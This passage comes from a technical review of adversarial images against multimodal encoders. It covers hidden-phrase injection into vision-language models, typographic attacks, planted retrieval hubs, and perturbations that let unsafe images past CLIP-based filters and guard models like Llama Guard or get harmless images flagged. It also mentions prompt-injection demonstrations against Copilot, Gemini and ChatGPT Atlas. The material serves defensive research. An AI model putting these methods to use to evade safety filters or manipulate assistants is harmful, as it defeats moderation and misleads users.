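The exact phrase appeared in only two answers, or 0.030%. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a screenshot of program code as a web browser and printed the attacker's web address. More often, the answer only vaguely reflected what the attacker wanted, such as by giving an invented account number instead of a card number.

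A study that counted every changed answer as a success would therefore report 66.4% for an attack that almost never achieved its aim. The very low planting rate is weaker evidence about other attacks. Liu and Lao built three images for each phrase, each against a different set of models, then used a separate method, AnyAttack, to convert them into faint patterns for ordinary pictures. They acknowledge that the conversion loses much of the exact wording. AnyAttack also scored 1% or less on closed models in the tests above.

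The result for BLIP-2 is harder to interpret. Liu and Lao suggest, among other possible causes, that the model compresses the image too much for the pattern to survive. But *Answer It or Not?* reports successful attacks on BLIP-2, so the model is not immune in general. The lack of any detectable change in 2,205 answers is also surprising, because even random noise can alter the wording of a description. It would be worth checking the test for faults.

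Liu and Lao also tested their most successful image once on GPT-4o, which mentioned "distortion / artifacts", read the code correctly and did not print the address. They kept no transcript and do not treat this single failed attempt as evidence that such images never transfer.

### A readable word in the picture

In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that attaching a written label to an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on the label. This simple attack requires no access to the model. They suggested that some of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or a written word.

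Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, studied which words are most likely to mislead a model when written on a photograph. They placed single yellow words, drawn from 579 ImageNet labels, on 30,940 photographs that OpenCLIP had classified correctly. Some words made the model choose the written label in fewer than 5% of photographs, and others in more than 20%. The attack succeeded more often when the cosine score between the word and the original photograph was higher, and less often when the model had been more confident of the correct label. Matching words to photographs by cosine score raised the rate of misclassification by 21% over random matching. Choosing words this way also made the attack more effective against InstructBLIP, a generative model.

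Anyone can see these words, and the pictures are ordinary. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, the dataset used to train this OpenCLIP model, contain text. A photograph with a word on it is therefore on the image manifold by any reasonable definition, so a defence that rejects only unnatural images would accept it.

CLIP's high score for a word written in a photograph may be accurate. The score estimates how much more often a text occurs with that image than with images in general, and online captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. If so, the mistake is to treat the score as a measure of which object is present.

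### Off the manifold in pixels, in embeddings or in both

According to the autoencoder and generative-model experiments described earlier, perturbed photographs mostly leave the manifold in pixel space. But they stay close to it, since a change of 1/255 is no larger than the rounding error in an ordinary image file, and camera noise can easily exceed it. Only the pattern of the change is unusual, so measuring the distance from ordinary photographs would probably not reveal the change.

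Whether an altered photograph is off the manifold in embedding space depends on the attack. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, ImageBind illusions had an average similarity of 0.96 with their target texts. Real image-text pairs averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the illusions scored about 13 standard deviations above a normal match. An embedding that close to a text must lie in or near the region of text embeddings, where the embeddings of photographs do not normally lie. These illusions are therefore off the manifold in embedding space as well as in pixel space.

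By contrast, illusions built only from a model's outputs scored 0.26 with their targets on ImageBind, slightly less than real pairs, so their scores don't indicate that the embeddings are unusual.

Zhang and colleagues also found that small edits such as blurring, mirroring and recompressing change an illusion's ImageBind embedding much more than an ordinary photograph's. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its edited versions was 0.88 for unaltered photographs but only 0.37 for illusions. This shows that the embedding changes sharply around an illusion, but it does not by itself show that the illusion lies off the manifold. Attackers can also avoid most of this instability, since illusions built to survive JPEG compression reached 0.78.

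The attacks on commercial chatbots try to match the features of a real photograph instead of a text, so their target is on the image manifold in embedding space. If such an attack worked perfectly, the altered picture would have the same embedding as an ordinary photograph of something else and could not be detected from its embedding.

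## Tests on image search systems

An image search engine compares each query with every stored image, so an attacker can affect thousands of searches by uploading one altered image. In one experiment, a photograph whose pixel values were changed by at most 16/255 ranked first for about 85% of 25,000 captions that described other photographs.

### Why some items match too many queries

In most large collections of embeddings, a few items, called hubs, are the nearest match for far more queries than the rest. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced hubs to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. In 3 dimensions, the counts were spread almost evenly around the average, with a skewness of 0.121. The skewness rose to 1.541 in 20 dimensions and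 5.445 in 100, because a few points had very high counts.

These were the points closest to the centre of the data. If each point has 100 coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve, most pairs of points are between 12 and 16 apart. A typical point is 14.1 from the others on average, but a point that lies two standard deviations closer to the centre than usual is only 13.1 from them. Since nearly all distances are similar, this small difference makes the central point one of the nearest neighbours of many other points. In 3 dimensions, most points have much closer neighbours of their own, so a central position matters less.

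Real data usually form several clusters, and Radovanović and colleagues found hubs near the clusters' centres. Across 50 datasets, the skewness correlated more strongly with the estimated dimension of the data (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62).

In text-to-image search, a hub is an image that lies unusually close to many of the texts. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, found one unmodified photograph that CLIP ranked first for 162 captions in COCO, a collection with about five captions per photograph.

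### One photograph for 21,000 captions

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, first posted in December 2024 and revised in 2026, describes how to make a hub on purpose. The researchers picked 100 COCO captions at random and averaged their embeddings. They then altered an unrelated photograph until its embedding pointed as nearly as possible towards that average. This maximises the photograph's mean score with the captions, because

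average of (x · yᵢ) = x · (average of yᵢ)

where x is the image embedding and the yᵢ are the caption embeddings. A master image has to match every text on its list, but a hub only has to win most searches.

With ImageBind, one such photograph ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 test captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The average cosine scores explain the difference:

| Pair compared in ImageBind | Average cosine score |
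|---|---|
| A random image and a text | 0.014 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The planted hub and the captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

The hub matches an arbitrary caption better than a typical photograph matches its own caption. Some photographs still rank above it in searches for their captions, because they match those captions much better than average.

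The last row shows the highest score that any image could reach. As with master images, the modality gap and the closeness of the captions (an average cosine of 0.219) put that limit well above the score of a true pair. Planted text can exploit the same weakness when people search with images. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) added short texts to such a collection, and five optimised tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to outrank the true captions for every targeted image. The paper suggests that this probably works because true pairs score low.

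The researchers made 100 hubs for each of four encoders. The table gives averages:

| Encoder | Hub ranked first | Correct image first, before and after | Correct image in top ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 48.4%, 10.9% | 81.0%, 79.8% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 48.5%, 11.3% | 81.1%, 79.9% |
| OpenCLIP, convolutional | 97.6% | 28.3%, 1.4% | 64.1%, 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 18.8%, 8.8% | 50.7%, 49.3% |

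A hub takes only one place in the results, so the correct image usually drops from first to second. Someone who looks through ten pictures will probably still find it, but a system that passes only the top result to a language model is much more vulnerable.

The attack on ImageBind also worked with a smaller perturbation limit. At 8/255, the hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions. Raising the limit from 16/255 to 64/255 added only about six percentage points, and using more than 100 sample captions barely helped.

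The attacker's knowledge of the queries matters more. Hubs built from captions written for videos ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions. This fell to 10.6% for hubs built from descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for those built from descriptions of birds. The 85% figure therefore depends on the attacker having a sample of the kind of query that people type.

### Searching with an image instead of text

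Some search engines accept a photograph as the query. The researchers tested this on a collection of bird photographs, where a result counts as correct if it shows the same species. Hubs rarely came first with the two strongest encoders, but they usually made the top ten:

| Encoder | Hub ranked first | Hub in top five | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% |

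The researchers suspect that hubs work less well against image queries than text queries because embeddings cluster by type. In ImageBind, two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random image and a text. Unlike a text query, a photograph used as a query therefore has close matches among the stored photographs, and the best of them can outscore a hub that is merely close to everything.

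The choice of collection may also have affected the results. Every picture shows a bird, so one hub can be fairly close to all the queries, which would help it reach the top ten. Each species also has many photographs that could rank first instead. A test on varied photographs would separate the effect of searching with images from the effect of using only bird pictures.

### Attacks without the encoder's weights

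To test transfer, the researchers built each hub on three of the four encoders and tried it on the fourth. Hubs ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on the transformer version of OpenCLIP, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on the convolutional OpenCLIP. As with adversarial illusions, transfer worked only between closely related encoders. The researchers argue that an attacker can often find a related encoder, because most deployed systems use one of a few popular ones.

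An attacker can also refine the image using only the target encoder's outputs. After 100,000 queries per hub, the hub ranked first for 0.7 to 5.0% of captions and in the top ten for 15 to 23%. The method worked on all four encoders, but was much less effective than transfer between related encoders.

The most realistic test used a sample application from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for storing and searching embeddings. The application finds pictures similar to one the user supplies. The researchers filled it with the bird photographs and added a hub built on the transformer version of OpenCLIP. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. The share of queries with a correct picture in first place fell only slightly, from 25.4% to 24.5%.

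The system tested was a tutorial program, not a customer's live service. The weakness also comes from the encoder, since a database that correctly returns the nearest embeddings will return a hub.

### Normalising scores against typical queries

Search engineers developed a remedy for natural hubs before anyone planted them in image collections. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, compare every stored item with a bank of typical queries and reduce the scores of items that match too many of them. The new score of item j is

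exp(β · s_j) / [exp(β · p_j1) + … + exp(β · p_jN)]

Here s_j is item j's cosine score with the user's query, p_j1 to p_jN are its scores with the N queries in the bank, and β is usually 20. The method makes this adjustment only if the item that would rank first without it also ranks first for at least one query in the bank.

An invented example with 1,000 queries in the bank shows which hubs this can stop:

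| Item | Score with the user's query | Scores with the bank | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photograph | 0.31 | 0.31 with one query, 0.05 with the rest | 0.15 |
| Hub for all queries | 0.40 | 0.40 with every query | 0.001 |
| Hub for one concept | 0.40 | 0.40 with one query, 0.05 with the rest | 0.52 |

The hub for all queries drops far below the photograph, but the hub for one concept stays on top because its scores with the bank resemble those of an ordinary photograph that matches one query very well.

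In the experiments with ImageBind, the researchers made two kinds of concept hub. For one kind, they chose a word and aimed the image at the captions containing it. For the other, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and aimed the image at one cluster.

| Hub and queries | Ranked first, no defence | Ranked first, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal hub, all captions | 85.1% | 0% |
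| Word hub, captions with the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Cluster hub, captions in the cluster | 100% | 95.3% |
| Cluster hub, unrelated captions | 8.6% | 0.1% |

Normalisation lowered the universal hub's median rank to about 700, but the hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions. The cluster hub kept almost all of its intended effect. It almost never came first in unrelated searches any more, but still reached the top ten in 7.6% of them, down from 18.4%. None of these hubs was designed to get past the defence, so an adaptive attack could do better.

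In ordinary searches, with no planted hub, normalisation slightly raised the share of captions whose correct image came first, from 48.4% to 49.9%. But the bank has to resemble the real queries. In the video searches of Bogolin and colleagues, an older form of normalisation using a bank of film descriptions cut the share of correct first results to 11.6%, from 14.9% without normalisation. Their own version, which adjusts only suspected hubs, left the share at 14.9%.

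The system has to compute a score in advance for every pairing of a stored image with a query in the bank. Bogolin and colleagues got good results with a few thousand queries, but 5,000 queries and a million images already require five billion scores. The hubness researchers expect that a real service would need millions or even billions of queries to cover what people might ask, and they think constantly recomputing the scores would take too much computation for a large collection that keeps changing. If the operator updates the scores only occasionally, a new hub remains effective until the next update.

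That estimate may be too pessimistic about updates, because adding an image only requires comparing it with the bank. The size of the bank is the harder problem, because a defence against concept hubs needs enough queries about every concept an attacker might choose.

Chowdhury and colleagues offer a faster method, which subtracts a penalty from each image's score based only on the few queries in the bank that match the image best. With a fast index, this takes less than a hundredth of the time of an exhaustive comparison. The method cut CLIP's largest natural hub from 162 captions to 48 and raised the share of correct first results on COCO from 30.4% to 37.5%. It was weaker than full normalisation against the universal planted hubs, which came first for only 3.3% of captions but reached the top ten for 45.2%.

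### Finding hubs and keeping them out

Another approach is to remove hubs instead of lowering their scores. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present a scanner that runs thousands of queries on a collection and flags items that appear in the results unusually often or for unusually varied queries. In a test with CLIP embeddings, they planted ten hubs among about 5,000 images. The ten items the scanner ranked as most suspicious included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

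Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. When the collection also held 15 harmless hubs that matched all kinds of queries, the harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list. A scan using only queries about the targeted topic found every planted hub, but an operator would have to run a separate scan for each topic.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, check items before they enter the collection, to keep hubs out of search results. Their system counts how many of 5,571 test queries would return a new item in the top ten, and holds the item for review if the count is too high. In the main test, on a collection of 100,000 text documents, it caught all the universal and concept hubs. The check took about 3% of the time needed to add a document. It held back about 1% of ordinary documents, but 86% of natural hubs.

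Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from separate checks for each topic. This is compatible with Habler and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction. The scanner's scores separated topic hubs from normal items almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.995), and it missed the hubs only because the review list had ten places. Flagging every item that passes a threshold would avoid that limit.

It is uncertain whether either check would catch the photographs described above. Habler and colleagues optimised embeddings directly instead of altering images, and Pathak and Sharma worked only with text. A word hub reached the top ten for 0.7% of COCO captions on other subjects. The average image in the collection of about 5,000 reaches the top ten for 0.2% of captions, so a word hub may be hard to distinguish from a moderately popular photograph.

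### What a planted image could do

Spam is the simplest use, since one picture can appear in thousands of unrelated searches. A concept hub would suit an advertiser better, because it appears mainly to people looking for a certain kind of product.

AI shopping assistants add a further risk that doesn't require a hub. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test with a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch". The researchers replaced one product's picture with a candy watch, altered so that its embedding resembled that of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others. The researchers changed only the screenshot, not Amazon's site.

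One hub leaves the correct image in second place, so an attacker who wanted to censor real pictures by keeping them out of the first ten results would need to upload about ten hubs. A check for near-duplicates might detect the hubs if they were too similar to each other.

A planted image can also make a question-answering system useless. Shereen and colleagues designed their altered document page to rank first and make the language model answer "I will not reply to you!" With CLIP as the search encoder, it did both for nearly every question. Giving the model five pages instead of one stopped the attack, but a page designed to counter this defence partly restored it. All three models that the researchers used to judge the answers usually recognised them as irrelevant. Pages optimised against a particular judge fooled that judge but not the others.

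None of these papers reports a real attack with an image hub. Habler and colleagues list "real-world incidents", but the two involving commercial products were demonstrations by security companies using text documents. Zenity Labs made Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers by planting one document, and Noma Security used a shared Google Doc with hidden instructions to extract private data through Google's Gemini.

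## Tests on safety filters built on image embeddings

Many filters that block nudity, violence and other unwanted pictures work on CLIP embeddings. A picture that CLIP encodes wrongly can therefore cause the filter to let through an unsafe picture or block a harmless one. In a test of four such filters, small perturbations reversed at least 99.8% of the initially correct classifications.

### A list of forbidden concepts

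The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter, called a safety checker, that examines each picture before the user sees it. Its developers released the code without documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what the checker does:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The checker computes the cosine score between this embedding and 17 stored text embeddings, one for each forbidden concept.
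3. If any score is above the threshold for that concept, the checker blocks the picture.

The 17 thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. If a picture scores highly with any of three further concepts, all describing children, the thresholds drop slightly, making the checker stricter.

All these thresholds are well below 0.3, the typical score of a good match. They overlap with the scores for mismatched paintings and titles in the test by Freiberger and colleagues. The numbers are only roughly comparable because those texts were longer than the checker's concepts.

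The checker is therefore likely to raise some false alarms. Rando and colleagues found that it blocked harmless abstract images. It also blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, which makes the checker more likely to block them.

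The checker also misses whole kinds of content, because all 17 concepts it checks for concern nudity or sex. It lets violent or gory pictures through even when CLIP represents them correctly. The developers stored the concepts only as embeddings to avoid exposing users to explicit words, but Rando and colleagues identified 15 of them exactly and came close on the other two.

### A classifier on top of the embedding

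The other common design replaces the list with a small classifier trained on labelled pictures. The best-known example is a detector of sexual content from LAION, the organisation that compiled the LAION-5B dataset of web images and captions. The detector feeds CLIP's image embedding into a four-layer network, which labels the picture safe or unsafe. LAION trained this network on 240,000 examples and left CLIP unchanged. It then used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the dataset, from a version for researchers.

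A classifier trained on image embeddings has an advantage over a filter based on a list of words. It learns where unsafe images lie among other images, so it does not need to compare images with text across the modality gap.

Q16, a filter for morally objectionable images, lies between the two designs. It compares the image embedding with two text embeddings, one for acceptable and one for objectionable content, which its developers optimised on labelled pictures. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still lists it among the tools for judging generated images. In that paper's version, a softmax turns the similarity scores into probabilities, so even an image that matches none of the stored texts gets a label.

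All these filters base their verdict on the embedding alone, so they inherit any error that an attack causes in it.

### The test of the LAION detector

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a simple detector of their own, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored one. They stored 500 pictures from each class of a public collection labelled as neutral, pornographic or suggestive. They then tested the detector on 1,000 other pictures from the neutral and pornographic classes.

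The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and knew the encoder's weights, but not which pictures the detector had stored. Croce and colleagues consider this partial knowledge realistic because many systems combine a public encoder with private data.

| Encoder | Unsafe pictures caught, unaltered | Unsafe pictures caught, altered | Altered unsafe pictures labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
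| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% |
| DreamSim, three encoders combined | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |
| Robust DINO | 84.4% | 67.1% | 26.9% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% |

The researchers made the robust versions by training encoders further on perturbed photographs, so that small changes to an image move its embedding less. This training barely reduced CLIP's performance on unaltered pictures. Combining three ordinary encoders gave almost no protection.

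The modality gap cannot explain these failures, because the detector compares images only with other images (DINO does not even have a text encoder).

The attack also made the detector flag harmless pictures. With ordinary CLIP, the share of harmless pictures that the detector labelled neutral fell from 89.4% to 1.0%. With robust CLIP, it fell from 88.6% to 50.6%, so the detector still labelled about half of them pornographic or suggestive.

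Croce and colleagues then attacked the LAION detector. The attacker again had CLIP's weights but not the small classifier's. To make the results comparable, they dropped the suggestive class from their own detector.

| Detector | Harmless accepted, unaltered | Unsafe caught, unaltered | Harmless accepted, altered | Unsafe caught, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
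| Nearest stored picture, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Nearest stored picture, robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and robust CLIP combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

On unaltered pictures, the LAION detector is the best single detector in both columns. Under attack, it missed more than 70% of unsafe pictures. When the researchers also gave the attacker the classifier's weights, the detector's accuracy fell to 0% on both unsafe and harmless pictures. The classifier is openly available, so an attacker who knows that a system uses it can have full access to it.

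The combined system rejects a picture if either detector labels it unsafe. To estimate its robustness, Croce and colleagues attacked the two detectors separately and counted an unsafe picture as missed only if both attacks succeeded. A real attacker would need one altered picture that passes both detectors, which is harder, so 91.0% is a lower bound on the system's robustness to attacks of this strength.

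That bound assumes the attacker lacks the LAION classifier's weights. If the attacker had them, the LAION detector would catch nothing, and the same calculation would give only the 82.8% that the robust detector catches alone. Even that figure was measured against an attacker who did not know the stored pictures.

The combination also rejects 10.4% of unaltered harmless pictures, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. If these rates held across the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B, nearly all of them harmless, the combination would discard about 600 million harmless images, and the detector alone about 100 million. Croce and colleagues think the loss is probably acceptable for cleaning training data. It would be harder to accept on a website where people upload their own photographs.

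Combining the detectors also makes it easier for an attacker to get harmless pictures blocked, since the attacker has to mislead only one of them. The combined system accepted 9.3% of the altered harmless pictures, compared with 56.4% for the robust detector alone.

### Ordinary errors and attacks compared

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of filters and content in *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 pictures from LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated images, and labelled them by hand using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy. The labels are uncertain, since the annotators' agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

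The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.79 and the LAION detector 0.74. These results are much weaker than those in the test by Croce and colleagues, probably because that test used clear-cut classes, whereas Qu and colleagues searched for potentially unsafe pictures and so collected many borderline ones.

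Most filters cover only a few of the categories. Q16 covers nine of the 11, but not sexual content, so researchers often combine it with the nudity detector NudeNet. Together they scored 0.67. Qu and colleagues also asked GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge the pictures. It scored 0.71 over all 11 categories, but checking 1,000 images took 50 minutes and cost about $20.

Filters trained only on photographs made more errors on AI-generated images. The checker's score for sexual content was 0.83 on web images and 0.73 on generated ones, and the LAION detector's fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in style, layout and image quality. A filter trained on generated images did better on them.

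To measure robustness, they perturbed images that each filter had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255). The table shows how many web images each filter still classified correctly under random noise and under two attacks that use the filter's weights.

| Filter | Random noise | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (CLIP) | 100% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
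| MultiHeaded (CLIP) | 100% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stable Diffusion checker (CLIP) | 100% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| LAION detector (CLIP) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet (no CLIP) | 100% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA (generative) | 94.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP (generative) | 99.5% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

Under projected gradient descent, the filters built on CLIP fail as completely as NudeNet. Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pretrained model such as CLIP makes a filter more robust, but they base this on averages that also include weaker attacks and random noise, which hardly affects any filter.

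The generative models did better, but a different attack worked best against them and left InstructBLIP with only 16.3% of its correct verdicts. Attacks are also harder to set up against a model that answers in sentences than against a classifier with two outputs, so the generative models may seem robust partly because the attacks suit them poorly.

Even without an attack, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images (14.4%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (42.5%). In a hypothetical example, people upload 10,000 hateful images to a site that uses Q16, and 1% of these images carry a successful perturbation. Q16 would miss about 3,000 of the unaltered images and 100 of the altered ones. While attackers are rare, ordinary errors let through far more hateful images than attacks do. But an attacker with a working method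 can use it on every upload, and the ordinary error rate does not predict how often it will succeed.

Missing concepts and attacks also need different remedies. Developers can add a missing concept to the list, though this causes more false alarms. Adding concepts does not help against an attack, which works on concepts the filter already covers, and a defence that looks for unnatural images would not help with a missing concept.

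### Guard models that also take the user's request

Newer systems often use a guard model, a generative vision-language model trained to judge safety. It receives the picture with the user's request and writes a verdict, usually with a category such as violent crime. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the open model LlavaGuard. Guard models can take context into account, unlike a filter that receives only an image embedding, but they still depend on an image encoder.

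Meta tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, the first Llama Guard model that accepts images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The share of harmful content it misclassified rose from 21% to 70%, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*: guard models flagging harmless requests as unsafe. In their scenario, an attacker spreads altered but harmless-looking pictures online, and the service refuses to help people who use them in ordinary requests. The attacker knows the guard model's weights but not what users will ask. The researchers altered everyday pictures from two collections and paired them with realistic requests. The table gives the share of these inputs that each guard model flagged as unsafe in the first and second collections.

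| Guard model | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4%, 80.5% | 82.8%, 84.3% |
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 77.5%, 74.0% | 79.2%, 78.7% |
| QwenGuard 1.2 | 80.6%, 78.4% | 85.9%, 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4%, 72.8% | 75.6%, 77.2% |

Without the perturbation, the models flagged at most 0.4% of the pictures. In 77 to 81% of cases, Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard assigned the perturbed picture to the category the researchers had chosen, such as violence or sexual content. On a service that penalises repeated violations, these attacks could harm users who have done nothing wrong.

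Ordinary image processing offered little protection. JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective smoothing filter lowered it to 61.4%. The dotted fooling images described earlier were much more fragile.

However, pictures built against one guard model worked on another in less than 4% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders. A service that keeps its guard model's weights private would therefore be much safer from this attack, though attacks designed to transfer between models might succeed more often.

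These results also cast doubt on a hopeful finding in *UnsafeBench*. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their labelled pictures, and 92.6% of its correct verdicts stayed correct under projected gradient descent. The guard models that Shi and colleagues tested had also been fine-tuned for safety, yet most of their verdicts changed. The two results are compatible, because Shi and colleagues allowed perturbations three to six times larger and used an attack designed for guard models. Still, fine-tuning on unaltered pictures is probably not a strong defence.

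Guard models also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on several collections, including two in which the model has to judge a picture with no accompanying request. The table shows their F1 scores on these two.

| Guard model | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.00 | 0.00 |
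| Llama Guard 4 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The researchers built the last model themselves, and LlavaGuard has an advantage on its own test set. Meta's models scored low partly because they are meant to judge conversations. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that Meta trained it jointly on text and multiple images. It scored between 0.43 and 0.64 when it also received a request.

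An F1 score of zero means that Llama Guard 3 Vision correctly flagged practically none of the unsafe pictures. But when Shi and colleagues gave it their altered harmless pictures without any text, it flagged 75 to 78% of them. The two studies used different pictures and may have worded their instructions differently, but the comparison suggests that a perturbation can make this model more likely to flag a picture than unsafe content does.

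The evidence on newer guard models is incomplete. Shi and colleagues did not attack Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma 2, and Wang and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4 with other models only on unaltered inputs. Their benchmark may also favour content that CLIP recognises, because it includes only pictures that CLIP scored above 0.3 for similarity to a description of something unsafe.

Dedicated guard models are not always better than general ones. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests models that accept several kinds of media, two of the three best moderators were general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 for avoiding oversensitivity, because it flagged a large share of harmless requests. A filter that blocks almost everything can look safe in a test that contains only dangerous inputs.

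### Removing unsafe associations from CLIP

Some researchers change the encoder itself so that it no longer represents unsafe content as unsafe. This makes search engines less likely to return unsafe pictures and image generators less likely to produce them.

Safe-CLIP, a 2024 method, fine-tunes CLIP on sets of four items: a safe picture, its caption, an unsafe picture and its caption. It moves the embeddings of the unsafe picture and its caption towards those of both safe items. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of safe items close to their original values.

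Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that Safe-CLIP lowers zero-shot accuracy by about 22%, which they attribute to two causes. First, the pairs in the training data can be poorly matched. For example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. Second, the contrastive loss pushes the unsafe item away from every safe caption in the batch except its paired one, including some that would have been better matches.

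SafeR-CLIP therefore uses CLIP's text encoder to find the safe caption closest to each unsafe one. It also compares the unsafe picture with only two captions. For one picture, this part of the loss is

log(1 + exp(s_unsafe − s_safe))

where s_unsafe is the picture's cosine score with its original unsafe caption and s_safe is its score with the chosen safe caption. The loss falls as the picture moves from the first caption towards the second, and other safe captions play no part. Training starts with easy pairs and gradually adds harder ones. Yousaf and colleagues report that this recovers up to 8% of zero-shot accuracy compared with earlier methods, while keeping a similar level of safety.

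Neither method is designed to resist adversarial perturbations. Their losses change where the encoder places unsafe pictures, but they do not penalise large shifts in an embedding when a few pixel values change slightly. An attacker with the new weights could presumably search for a perturbation as before. Robust training, by contrast, limits how far small changes can move an embedding but leaves the unsafe associations in place.

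Removing those associations could even harm a filter. The LAION detector works because CLIP places pornographic pictures away from harmless ones. If a developer replaced the detector's encoder with Safe-CLIP and kept the old classifier, unsafe pictures would land among the safe ones and might pass even without an attack. A system that combines a filter with search or image generation could use Safe-CLIP for search or generation and a separate, robust encoder for the filter.

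## Tests of scores and detectors meant to reject such images

A system that cannot label a strange image correctly could still refuse to label it. Some methods refuse when the model's confidence is low, and others look for signs of tampering. Many do well on standard test sets, but most lose much of their accuracy when the attacker takes the method into account, and some rank attacked images as more trustworthy than ordinary ones.

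### Rejecting images that fit no label

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score called maximum concept matching, which later studies use as a baseline. It is the largest softmax share over the K labels on the list, but with a temperature τ of 1 instead of CLIP's 1/100:

score = max over k of exp(s_k / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)]

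The system accepts an image if this score is above a threshold, which the operator typically sets so that 95% of images whose correct label is on the list pass. In one experiment with 100 labels, the threshold was about 0.011, barely above the 0.01 that each label would get from an even split.

At τ = 1, the score is close to exp(best cosine score − average cosine score) / K. It measures how far the best label stands out from the average one, so any general tendency of the image to match text cancels out. This helps when there are many labels. Using the score with the 1,000 ImageNet labels, Ming and colleagues got an AUROC of 90.8% for separating ImageNet photographs from pictures of scenes, textures and wild species, compared with 83.6% for the best cosine score alone. However, 42.7% of the unfamiliar pictures passed at the 95% threshold.

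The same cancellation should stop master images. Applying the formula to the scores that Freiberger and colleagues published for the ten painting titles gives these results:

| Image | Maximum concept matching, τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| The ten real paintings | 11.2–12.1% |
| Random noise | 10.4% |
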